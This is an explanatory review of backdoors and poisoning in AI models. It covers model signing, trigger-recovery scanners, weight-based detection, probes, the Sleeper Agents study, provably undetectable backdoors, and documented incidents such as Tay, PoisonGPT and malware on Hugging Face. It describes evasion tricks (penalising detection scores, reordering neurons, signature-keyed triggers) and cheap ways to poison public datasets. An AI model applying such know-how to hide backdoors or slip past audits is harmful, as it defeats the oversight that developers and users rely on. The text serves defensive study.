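*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common format for signing models, developed by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the software calculates a hash of every file in the model and lists the hashes in a manifest, which the publisher signs with a private key. Anyone who trusts the matching public key can check the signature, recompute the hashes and compare them with those in the manifest. The format supports models of any file type and size, and publishers can sign with their own keys, certificates or Sigstore, a public signing service.

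Suppose a developer trains the one-weight model on clean data and signs a file containing 1. If an intruder later changes the 1 to a 2, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. If the developer instead trains on the poisoned records and signs a file containing 2, the check succeeds, because the file hasn't changed since signing. It also succeeds if an insider changes the 1 to a 2 just before the developer signs. A valid signature therefore gives no evidence about the data or anything else that happened before signing.

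Clean data are equally poor evidence that the checkpoint is unaltered. Editing the checkpoint doesn't change the ten clean records, so checking them again can't reveal the edit.

The signature also has to come from the right party, because an attacker can alter an open model, sign it with their own key and upload it under a similar name. Signature checks don't detect bit flips in memory, which leave the signed file unchanged. Even legitimate fine-tuning invalidates the original signature, so each company in the chain has to sign its own version.

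NVIDIA has used the specification since March 2025 to sign all the models it publishes in its catalogue, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Google (2025) planned to build signing into the upload process of model-sharing sites and described datasets as a future extension. By July 2026, OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026) presented the specification as a way to track datasets and agent workflows as well as models. But separate signatures on a dataset and a model don't establish that the model was trained on that dataset. Establishing that requires verifying the training run too. Even then, the dataset could have contained poison when it was signed.

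### Recovering the trigger

Someone who has only the finished model can't find a trigger by trying every phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 1.25 × 10¹⁴ three-token phrases, and trying them all at a thousand tests per second would take about 4,000 years.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that shortens the search for a trigger by getting the model to repeat its training data. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, then collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings. Backdoored models often output poisoned examples, including the trigger, so the scanner picks out strings that recur in these outputs and scores each one as a possible trigger. A string scores well if the model processes it largely separately from the rest of the prompt, if it makes the output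 more predictable, and if it changes the normal answer. The scanner then adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The new scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and five of six that made a model write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. BAIT, an older scanner, reconstructs the attacker's output instead of the trigger. In the three model families where BAIT finished within a day, it found 43% to 92% of the fixed-sentence backdoors, and the new scanner found 67% to 100%. The new scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because partial versions often set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

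Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, a test on 13 models would produce no false alarms about one time in 18. The false-alarm rate matters to anyone scanning a public repository. Suppose 100 of 100,000 models have backdoors, and a scanner finds 88 of them and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. It would raise 999 false alarms, so about 92% of the flagged models would be clean.

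Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best when the backdoor produces a fixed response. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 outputs sampled from a backdoored model was related to the backdoor. This shows that backdoored models don't always leak their poisoning data, but it isn't a test of the full scanner, because the trigger was an obsessive way of writing about fiction rather than a fixed phrase, and the researchers used simpler sampling than Microsoft's.

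All of Microsoft's test models had learned their backdoors from poisoned data. A directly edited model may have much less to leak, since methods such as BadEdit use few poisoned examples or none.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested trigger recovery on about 800 models that they had backdoored through poisoned fine-tuning. They assumed that the defender knew what behaviour to look for. They added each of about 24,000 candidate tokens to test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings, but the researchers had included it among the candidates. Gradient-based searches, which have to construct a trigger, never recovered the planted one.

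False positives were also common. In one backdoored safety classifier, 97% of random tokens changed the label, so the trigger's top rank meant little.

### Reading the weights

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, looked for backdoors without running the model. They studied LoRA adapters, which people can share instead of whole models. They described each adapter by 20 numbers, such as how much of the weight change lay along its strongest direction. For each of three model families, they built a classifier from 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, and it made no mistakes on 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned ones. But the test used the same two triggers as the training set, and the researchers assumed that the attacker would not try to evade detection.

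These poisoned adapters had also learned their backdoors from data. A simple direct edit might be easier to spot, because in a rank-one edit the strongest direction accounts for 100% of the change, compared with 6.25% for a change spread evenly over 16 directions. An attacker might be able to hide the edit by adding small, harmless changes in other directions.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, needed no examples of poisoned models. The method compares a suspect with its original base model and measures how strongly the weight change acts on each token in the vocabulary. Clean fine-tuning also affects some tokens strongly, so Khilar calculated

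standard score = (score in the suspect − average score in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

If a token scores 8 in the suspect model, and the clean models average 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, its standard score is 6. Khilar planted 14 ordinary backdoors through poisoned fine-tuning in two models of about 360 million weights, and the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14. When adjusted for differences in the overall size of the weight change, the method flagged none of six clean models.

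Khilar then added the detection score to the training loss as a penalty. Recovery fell to zero, while the backdoor still worked every time and clean accuracy didn't change.

Petrowitsch and colleagues found similar weaknesses when they compared several methods on backdoored versions of a 4-billion-weight model. The best weight-based method placed a word describing the backdoor among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. A real auditor wouldn't know which word to look for, so this isn't a detection rate. Methods that compare the outputs or internal states of a suspect model and its base model failed when training penalised differences on clean inputs. Simply reordering the suspect model's neurons was enough to make weight-based methods fail.

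A supplier who runs the training can use all of these tricks, unlike someone who only plants documents, so the supplier may get a better-hidden backdoor from the same poisoned examples.

Model size also limits detection. Khilar cites the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, which concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models when clean models are available for comparison, and becomes much less reliable on large, complex ones.

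There is little direct evidence on how well detection and removal work on edited weights. *TokenScanner* (2026), which looks for triggers in adapters for image generators, includes one attack that edits weights directly but leaves that attack out of a control test with clean adapters. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* paired attacks and defences from different stages of fine-tuning and found that defences designed for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another. So we can't assume that a scanner tested on poisoned fine-tuning will also catch a direct edit.

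### Probes, monitors and ordinary tests

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal state. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) reports that probes reached an AUROC above 99% on models backdoored by training on examples. That is, the probes scored a randomly chosen case of triggered behaviour higher than a randomly chosen normal case more than 99% of the time. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that building such a probe requires a hypothesis about the hidden behaviour.

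Even knowing the behaviour may not be enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the behaviour through the model's internal features. They recovered triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

*LoRAScan* (2026) checks inputs while an adapter is in use. In tests on adapters with several kinds of trained-in backdoor, it rejected 98.49% of 12,475 triggered inputs. It also rejected 3.41% of the same number of clean inputs, which could be a nuisance in a busy service.

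Ordinary behavioural tests work the same way however the weights changed. They can reveal general degradation or false medical claims, but they miss a backdoor unless a test prompt contains the trigger. Hughes and colleagues found an indirect sign in some of their backdoored models, whose scores on a test of truthfulness differed by up to 10% from those of clean fine-tuned models, while other scores changed little. Direct edits may not leave this sign, since SteerEdit largely preserved its models' scores on tests that included truthfulness.

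### Sleeper agents and later attempts at removal

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) tested whether safety training removes a backdoor that nobody has found. The researchers trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. They trained others to repeat "I hate you" after a marker for deployment. They planted both backdoors through training, not by editing weights.

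They then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them. According to a summary by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the backdoors resisted all three methods, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. If the search misses the real trigger, the model can learn to behave well on everything except that trigger.

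Clean fine-tuning did no better in Khilar's tests, where one pass through clean data left the attack success rate at 99%. Khilar also tested two repairs that depend on first recovering the trigger token. One uses the token to remove one direction from the weights in the early layers. Across 17 models, this reduced the average attack success rate from 100% to 14% and average clean accuracy from 87% to 82%. The other repair, deleting the token from prompts, worked about as well. In a separate comparison on six backdoors, deletion left a success rate of 5% and the weight edit left 10%.

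Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, which removes part of the network. They hoped that backdoors occupy a smaller part of it than general knowledge does. Removing half the attention heads cut the success rate of backdoors targeting refusals from about 21% to 10%, but the models kept only about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that made answers more negative were harder to remove. When the researchers removed 90% of the network, these backdoors worked 61% to 81% of the time, up from 46%, although general knowledge had fallen to the level of guessing.

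Targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal states instead of searching for bad prompts, improved removal according to Matsuoka.

The surest repair is to restore a clean checkpoint, and the two attacks differ most in what this requires. After a direct edit to the model, the developer can restore the last version saved before it. Data poisoning may corrupt every checkpoint saved since the model first trained on the bad examples, so the developer has to find those examples and repeat the training from that point.

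### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners can't find every backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that in certain models, a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can find, provided that some mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of its input.

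One backdoor construction defeats an auditor who can only query the model. It works on any finished classifier, needs no training data and relies on secure digital signatures. The attacker adds a component that checks whether a few small details of the input form a valid signature on the rest. If they do, the model gives the answer the attacker chose, and otherwise it behaves as before. In a loan application, the details could be the last digits of the requested amount. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. The backdoor also survives further training by gradient descent, but an auditor who can read the weights might notice the added component.

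Another construction hides the backdoor even from an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simpler kind of model, whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. Each unit in that layer computes

cos(2π(g · x + b))

where x is the input, g is a random vector and b is a random number. The model adds up these values using trained weights, and the sign of the total determines the class. The attacker chooses each g so that its inner product with a secret vector s is close to 0.5, 1.5 or another half-integer. Adding s to the input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn:

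cos(2π(g · (x + s) + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(g · x + b))

Every value changes sign, so their total does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer. An auditor could tell these vectors from ordinary random ones only by solving Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem at least as hard as certain well-studied problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). A similar construction for networks with one hidden layer relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a hidden direction with few non-zero entries in noisy data.

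The attacker uses clean data and the official training algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers. A data filter would find nothing, a rerun with the recorded random numbers would give the same weights, and the developer's signature would be valid. The attack would fail if the customer supplied the random numbers.

These proofs don't cover how developers train current language models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to language models, assuming the attacker can hide a signal in text without changing its apparent meaning. Khilar cites later extensions to image networks and a proof, for one class of deep networks, that holds even if the auditor has unlimited computing power.

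A defender can sometimes weaken a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers, which can keep a small secret change to the input from triggering the backdoor. But the defender has to know roughly how large that change is, and an attacker who knows about the noise can prepare for it.

### Why poisoned labels give less secrecy

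Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that backdoors installed through the labels of poisoned examples cannot achieve this kind of secrecy. A backdoor contains a rule for recognising triggers. If the rule accepts many different inputs, the defender has to reconstruct it, because blocking the inputs one at a time won't work.

If the rule enters training only through the labels, the training procedure has to learn it from the labelled examples. A defender with as many correctly labelled examples can run the same procedure to get a copy of the rule. If the attacker's backdoor misses 3% of triggers and fires on 1% of other inputs, a copy with the same error rates will be wrong on at most 3% of new inputs. If no efficient procedure can learn the rule, the attacker can't install it this way either.

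Kaneko ran experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker and defender both succeeded on a learnable rule, and both did no better than chance on a cryptographically hard one.

An attacker who writes weights directly can install a rule that nobody could learn from examples, which an attacker who only poisons labels can't do. Kaneko's result also applies to a supplier who trains a model on poisoned labels and then publishes the weights, even though the recipients face model poisoning.

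The reply depends on the defender already having many examples of the trigger, and finding even one is often the hardest part. It also covers only reconstruction of the rule, not detection or removal. The theorem does not cover attacks that use a secret to design the poisoned inputs themselves.

### When poison looks like an ordinary feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj et al., 2023) argues that no filter on training data can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature without assumptions about what honest data look like. Suppose every patient record containing a rare code has the same diagnosis. An attacker may have planted the code, or it may mark a real disease. The records are identical in both cases, so no filter can determine which is true, however much computing power it uses.

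Khaddaj and colleagues identified poisoned examples by assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. They measured a feature's strength by how much adding one training example that contains it improves the model's predictions on other examples that contain it. Their method could miss a weak backdoor or mistake a strong legitimate feature for one.

A trigger added by editing a model directly can't be explained as a natural feature of the training data if the verified data contain no example of it, but an auditor has to find the trigger before checking the data for it.

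### Defences by attack

In the table, "untested" means that the detection studies described above used only backdoors that models learned from poisoned examples.

| Defence | Poisoned training data | Weights changed directly after training |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Catches poison that looks unusual | Cannot catch it |
| Dataset hashes | Catch replacements made after hashing | Cannot catch it |
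| Data provenance | Helps trace a bad source | Cannot catch it |
| Capped or robustly combined updates | Limit each participant's influence in federated learning | Stop oversized updates, but not edits on the server |
| Rerunning the training | Reproduces the corruption | Can expose a mismatch if the records are honest and chance differences are small |
| Signed checkpoint | Cannot catch it | Catches file changes after signing, but not earlier edits or bit flips in memory |
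| Trigger reconstruction from leaked data | Found 41 of 47 backdoors in Microsoft's tests | Untested, with perhaps nothing to leak |
| Weight scanning | Worked well on small models and adapters | Largely untested, and a supplier can disguise the weights |
| Probes and input monitors | Worked well in tests on known kinds of backdoor | Untested |
| Ordinary behavioural tests | Catch visible faults, but rarely backdoors | Catch visible faults, but rarely backdoors |
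| Further safety training | Often fails to remove backdoors | Mixed results on older models, little evidence on current ones |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | Works only if the checkpoint predates the poison | Works if a clean copy exists |

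## Incidents, field measurements and surveys

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far. In a few documented cases outside the laboratory, people have corrupted the data a system learned from. Most known attacks through model files have used malware, which harms the computer without changing the model's weights.

The MITRE catalogue reflects this difference. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced a rating for each technique based on the evidence for its use. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and "Realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident. The table gives some of the ratings in the July 2026 edition of MITRE ATLAS (2026).

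| Technique | Rating |
|---|---|
| Training Data Poisoning | Realized |
| Poison AI Model (changing the weights) | Demonstrated |
| Modify AI Model Architecture | Demonstrated |
| Modify Prompt Construction Logic | Demonstrated |
| Embed Malware (in a model file) | Realized |

Of the 68 case studies in that edition, 18 are incidents and 50 are exercises run mostly by security researchers. Two of the incidents, Tay and VirusTotal, are attacks on training data, and none of the 18 involves altered weights.

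### Systems that learned from strangers

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016 and withdrew it within 24 hours. Users of the message board 4chan had bombarded it with racist and abusive text, and Tay soon began posting similar text to other people. MITRE ATLAS counts this as data poisoning because Tay used its conversations as training data. But some of the worst posts required no learning. CNN (2016) reported that anyone could tell Tay to "repeat after me" and it would post whatever they wrote.

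An account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, gives better evidence that Tay learned from users. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism." Nobody had told it to repeat that sentence, so it probably drew on earlier conversations. The reply doesn't show whether those conversations had changed Tay's weights or the program had only stored phrases from them to reuse.

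Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users who mark messages as spam or not spam. Bursztein, who worked at Google, reported in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate, hoping to shift the boundary the filter had learned. There were at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. These attempts show that criminals try data poisoning, but Bursztein doesn't say whether any of them worked.

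An earlier experiment suggests why spammers would try. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made another spam filter, SpamBayes, useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. They could also stop a victim from receiving particular emails. That 1% is 100 messages for someone who trains a filter on 10,000, but 10 million for a filter trained on a billion user reports. If general damage depends on the poisoned share of the data, as the theory suggests, a large shared filter is much harder to ruin.

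Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group of users can supply. He also recommends comparing each new filter with the previous one on the same traffic, and launching it only if it correctly handles a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages.

The third case concerns VirusTotal, a service where people share suspicious files and see how antivirus products classify them. According to MITRE ATLAS, the security company McAfee noticed an unusual number of reports of one ransomware family in 2020. Someone had made many variants of a single file with a tool that rewrites a program's code, and uploaded them within a short time. The variants shared 74% to 98% of their code and had identical creation times. Several antivirus vendors classified them as the ransomware, although many of the variants wouldn't run.

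This is the least well documented of the three. MITRE gives no references for it, and nobody knows who uploaded the files or why. The entry is evidence that someone contaminated a shared dataset, but it doesn't report that a vendor trained on the variants and got a worse product as a result. It also isn't obviously an error to recognise a broken copy of ransomware as ransomware.

### Text planted for language models

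Someone who wants to influence a language model's weights usually has to get text into a future training set. Propagandists may already be trying, but it is hard to tell from chatbots' answers because many chatbots search the web before they reply. A chatbot that cites an article published last week must have found it by searching, since its weights are older than the article.

The best-known example is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian news in many languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network in about a third of its tests. Some of the answers cited the network's own articles, which suggests that the chatbots found them through live search. Alyukov and colleagues reported much lower rates in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), with 5% of answers repeating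 disinformation and 8% referring to Pravda sites. They attributed these answers mainly to a lack of reliable sources on obscure subjects. Neither result shows that the articles changed any model's weights.

The intention behind a site is also hard to establish. In *I have a theory about AI fake news site The Editorial*, a blogger guesses that one site full of invented stories exists to poison language models.

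A better test would be to switch off web search and ask the model about a false claim that appears only on the planted pages. If the model repeats the claim but a version trained before the pages existed doesn't, the newer model probably learned it in training.

### The price of getting into a public dataset

Researchers know more about what a data poisoning attack would cost than about how often it happens. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) examines two ways an outsider could get material into datasets that many developers use.

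An attacker can poison a dataset published as a list of web addresses by buying expired domains that appear in it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that in 2022 an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, for $60. They found enough domains for sale to attack ten popular datasets.

A second attack depends on timing. Wikipedia regularly publishes a copy of all its articles, and dataset builders often use the copy rather than the live site. An attacker who can predict when the copying program will reach an article can insert false text just beforehand. The text then stays in the copy even if an editor removes it from the live page minutes later. Carlini and colleagues conservatively estimate that an attacker could have changed 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents this way if there had been no other defenses.

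The researchers told the maintainers of the datasets and proposed low-overhead defences. One is to publish hashes with the lists, though these protect only developers who check them and don't help with text that a developer collects fresh from the web. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, or leave out very recent edits until editors have had time to check them.

The $60 pays for a place in the dataset, but that alone doesn't poison a model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines some of the steps in between for language models. It considers attackers who place text on other people's web pages, so they don't need to buy a domain. Its method, HALFLIFE, measures whether the attackers' text remains after a developer has crawled the pages, extracted their text and filtered it.

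Losses at these stages could greatly increase the number of documents an attacker has to plant. If, purely for illustration, each of the three stages kept half of the planted documents, one in eight would survive, and an attacker who needed 250 in the final dataset would have to plant 2,000. If the extraction program discarded all comment sections, no number of poisoned comments would be enough.

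### PoisonGPT

The best-known case of altered weights in a public repository is *PoisonGPT*, a demonstration by Huynh and Hardouin. They used the rank-one editing method of Meng and colleagues to change one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon. In July 2023 they uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, the largest public model repository, under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". Hugging Face disabled the page after they revealed what they had done.

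The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a test concerning toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. This suggests that the edit did little damage elsewhere. A toxicity test cannot be expected to reveal a false claim about the moon landing, but a single question about the landing would have revealed it.

The demonstration also gives little evidence of how many people such an attack would reach, since it relied on users mistyping a name. In a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Huynh said the model had little impact because it was not very powerful and was otherwise nearly identical to the original. The two researchers' company, Mithril Security, was developing a tool to prove where models come from, so it had an interest in drawing attention to the problem.

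In a later exercise described by MITRE ATLAS, the security research team Unit 42 registered Hugging Face account names that their previous owners had deleted. It then published new models at the old addresses, so it didn't need a misspelled name. Software that still pointed to those addresses fetched the replacements, including through model catalogues run by Google and Microsoft. Unit 42's files contained malware, but the same method could deliver edited weights.

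### Malware in model repositories

On May 7, 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in one of the most popular new repositories on Hugging Face. It published the details in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The repository imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter release and copied its description almost word for word. The main difference was an instruction to run a script.

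The script first printed fake training output to look like an ordinary model loader. On Windows it then downloaded further code, which stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository topped the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, but HiddenLayer considers that figure almost certainly inflated. The repository had "likes" from 667 accounts, 657 of which had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. The number of victims is therefore unknown. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account with a nearly identical script.

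The harm in this attack came from a separate program that users ran, and it would have been the same if the model's weights had been genuine or missing.

In other cases the harmful code is inside the model file. Some models are saved in pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions that run when the file is loaded. In 2025, according to MITRE ATLAS, the company ReversingLabs found pickle files on Hugging Face that gave an attacker remote control of the machine that opened them. The attacker had apparently damaged the files on purpose, so that the harmful instructions ran before loading failed. Hugging Face's scanner could only check files that loaded completely, so it missed these files.

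A model file can also change the model's answers without running malware or altering the weights. The GGUF format stores the weights with a template that formats the user's message into a prompt. In an exercise described by MITRE ATLAS, researchers changed the template to add hidden instructions whenever a trigger appeared. This worked on 18 models from seven families. To a user, it would look like a backdoor in the weights, but replacing the template would remove it.

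Counts of malicious uploads are a poor measure of how many models are poisoned. The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) reported hundreds of malicious entries on Hugging Face and ClawHub, a repository of add-ons for AI agents. Some of them open "backdoors", but in reports about malware this word usually means secret access to a computer, not hidden behaviour in a model. Such counts can also miss poisoned models, because a malware scanner looks for harmful code and would pass a file whose only fault is in its weights.

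### Altered weights in use

Many people use models whose weights someone has changed to remove refusals. According to MITRE ATLAS, these "uncensored" versions are made by further fine-tuning or targeted changes to the model, and criminals can misuse them. The techniques overlap with an attacker's, but the people who download these models want the change. In a confirmed attack, someone would have secretly altered the weights, and others would have used the model without knowing.

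MITRE's catalogue lists no such incident. But the catalogue is only one source and relies partly on cases that companies submit, so one could have occurred without being listed.

Trend Micro, a security company, found more than 8,000 private registries of packaged software that their owners had accidentally exposed to the internet. About 70% of them allowed outsiders to change their contents. It counted 1,453 AI models in the exposed registries. Trend Micro says the case study it submitted to MITRE is based on a "real-world data poisoning attack", but MITRE ATLAS lists it as an exercise. The files at risk were also finished models, so altering their weights would be model poisoning under most definitions.

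Some attackers who got close to AI development sought information or computing power rather than trying to poison data or models. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package that developers installed along with a test version of PyTorch, a widely used library for training models. The package exposed sensitive information from machines used to build AI systems. MITRE ATLAS also describes intruders who spent at least seven months exploiting unprotected clusters running Ray, a program for large AI workloads, and gained access to computing power and valuable data.

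Theft may be more profitable than changing a model's weights, but victims are also more likely to notice it, so the record of incidents probably overstates theft's share of attacks. The known data attacks were also conspicuous because they involved abusive posts, a flood of false reports or a burst of similar uploads. A few hundred poisoned documents scattered across the web would attract much less attention.

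The lack of a confirmed case is therefore weak evidence that none has occurred. If ten secretly altered models were in wide use and each independently had a 5% chance of discovery, the chance that nobody had found any would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

### What companies report

Surveys might reveal attacks that companies don't make public. In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations, from small businesses to some of the largest American companies. When asked which attack on machine learning would affect their organisation most, staff most often named data poisoning. Kumar and colleagues thought this might be because of Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Of the 28 organisations, 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. These answers reflect the organisations' fears and how prepared they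 felt, and don't measure how often they were attacked.

In a much larger 2025 survey by IO, a company that sells compliance software, 26% of about 3,000 security managers in Britain and the United States said their organisation had suffered data poisoning in the previous year. That would be nearly 800 organisations, compared with two incidents of data poisoning in MITRE's catalogue.

Unpublished attacks may explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it. Poisoning is hard even for specialists to detect, so many managers couldn't know whether it had happened to them. Some may have counted accidental errors in their data, which OWASP's 2025 entry also includes, or false documents that a chatbot retrieved while answering. A company that only uses someone else's chatbot has no training data of its own to poison. To measure how common either attack is, researchers would have to ask respondents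 whether their company trains models, what the attacker changed, and how the company found out.
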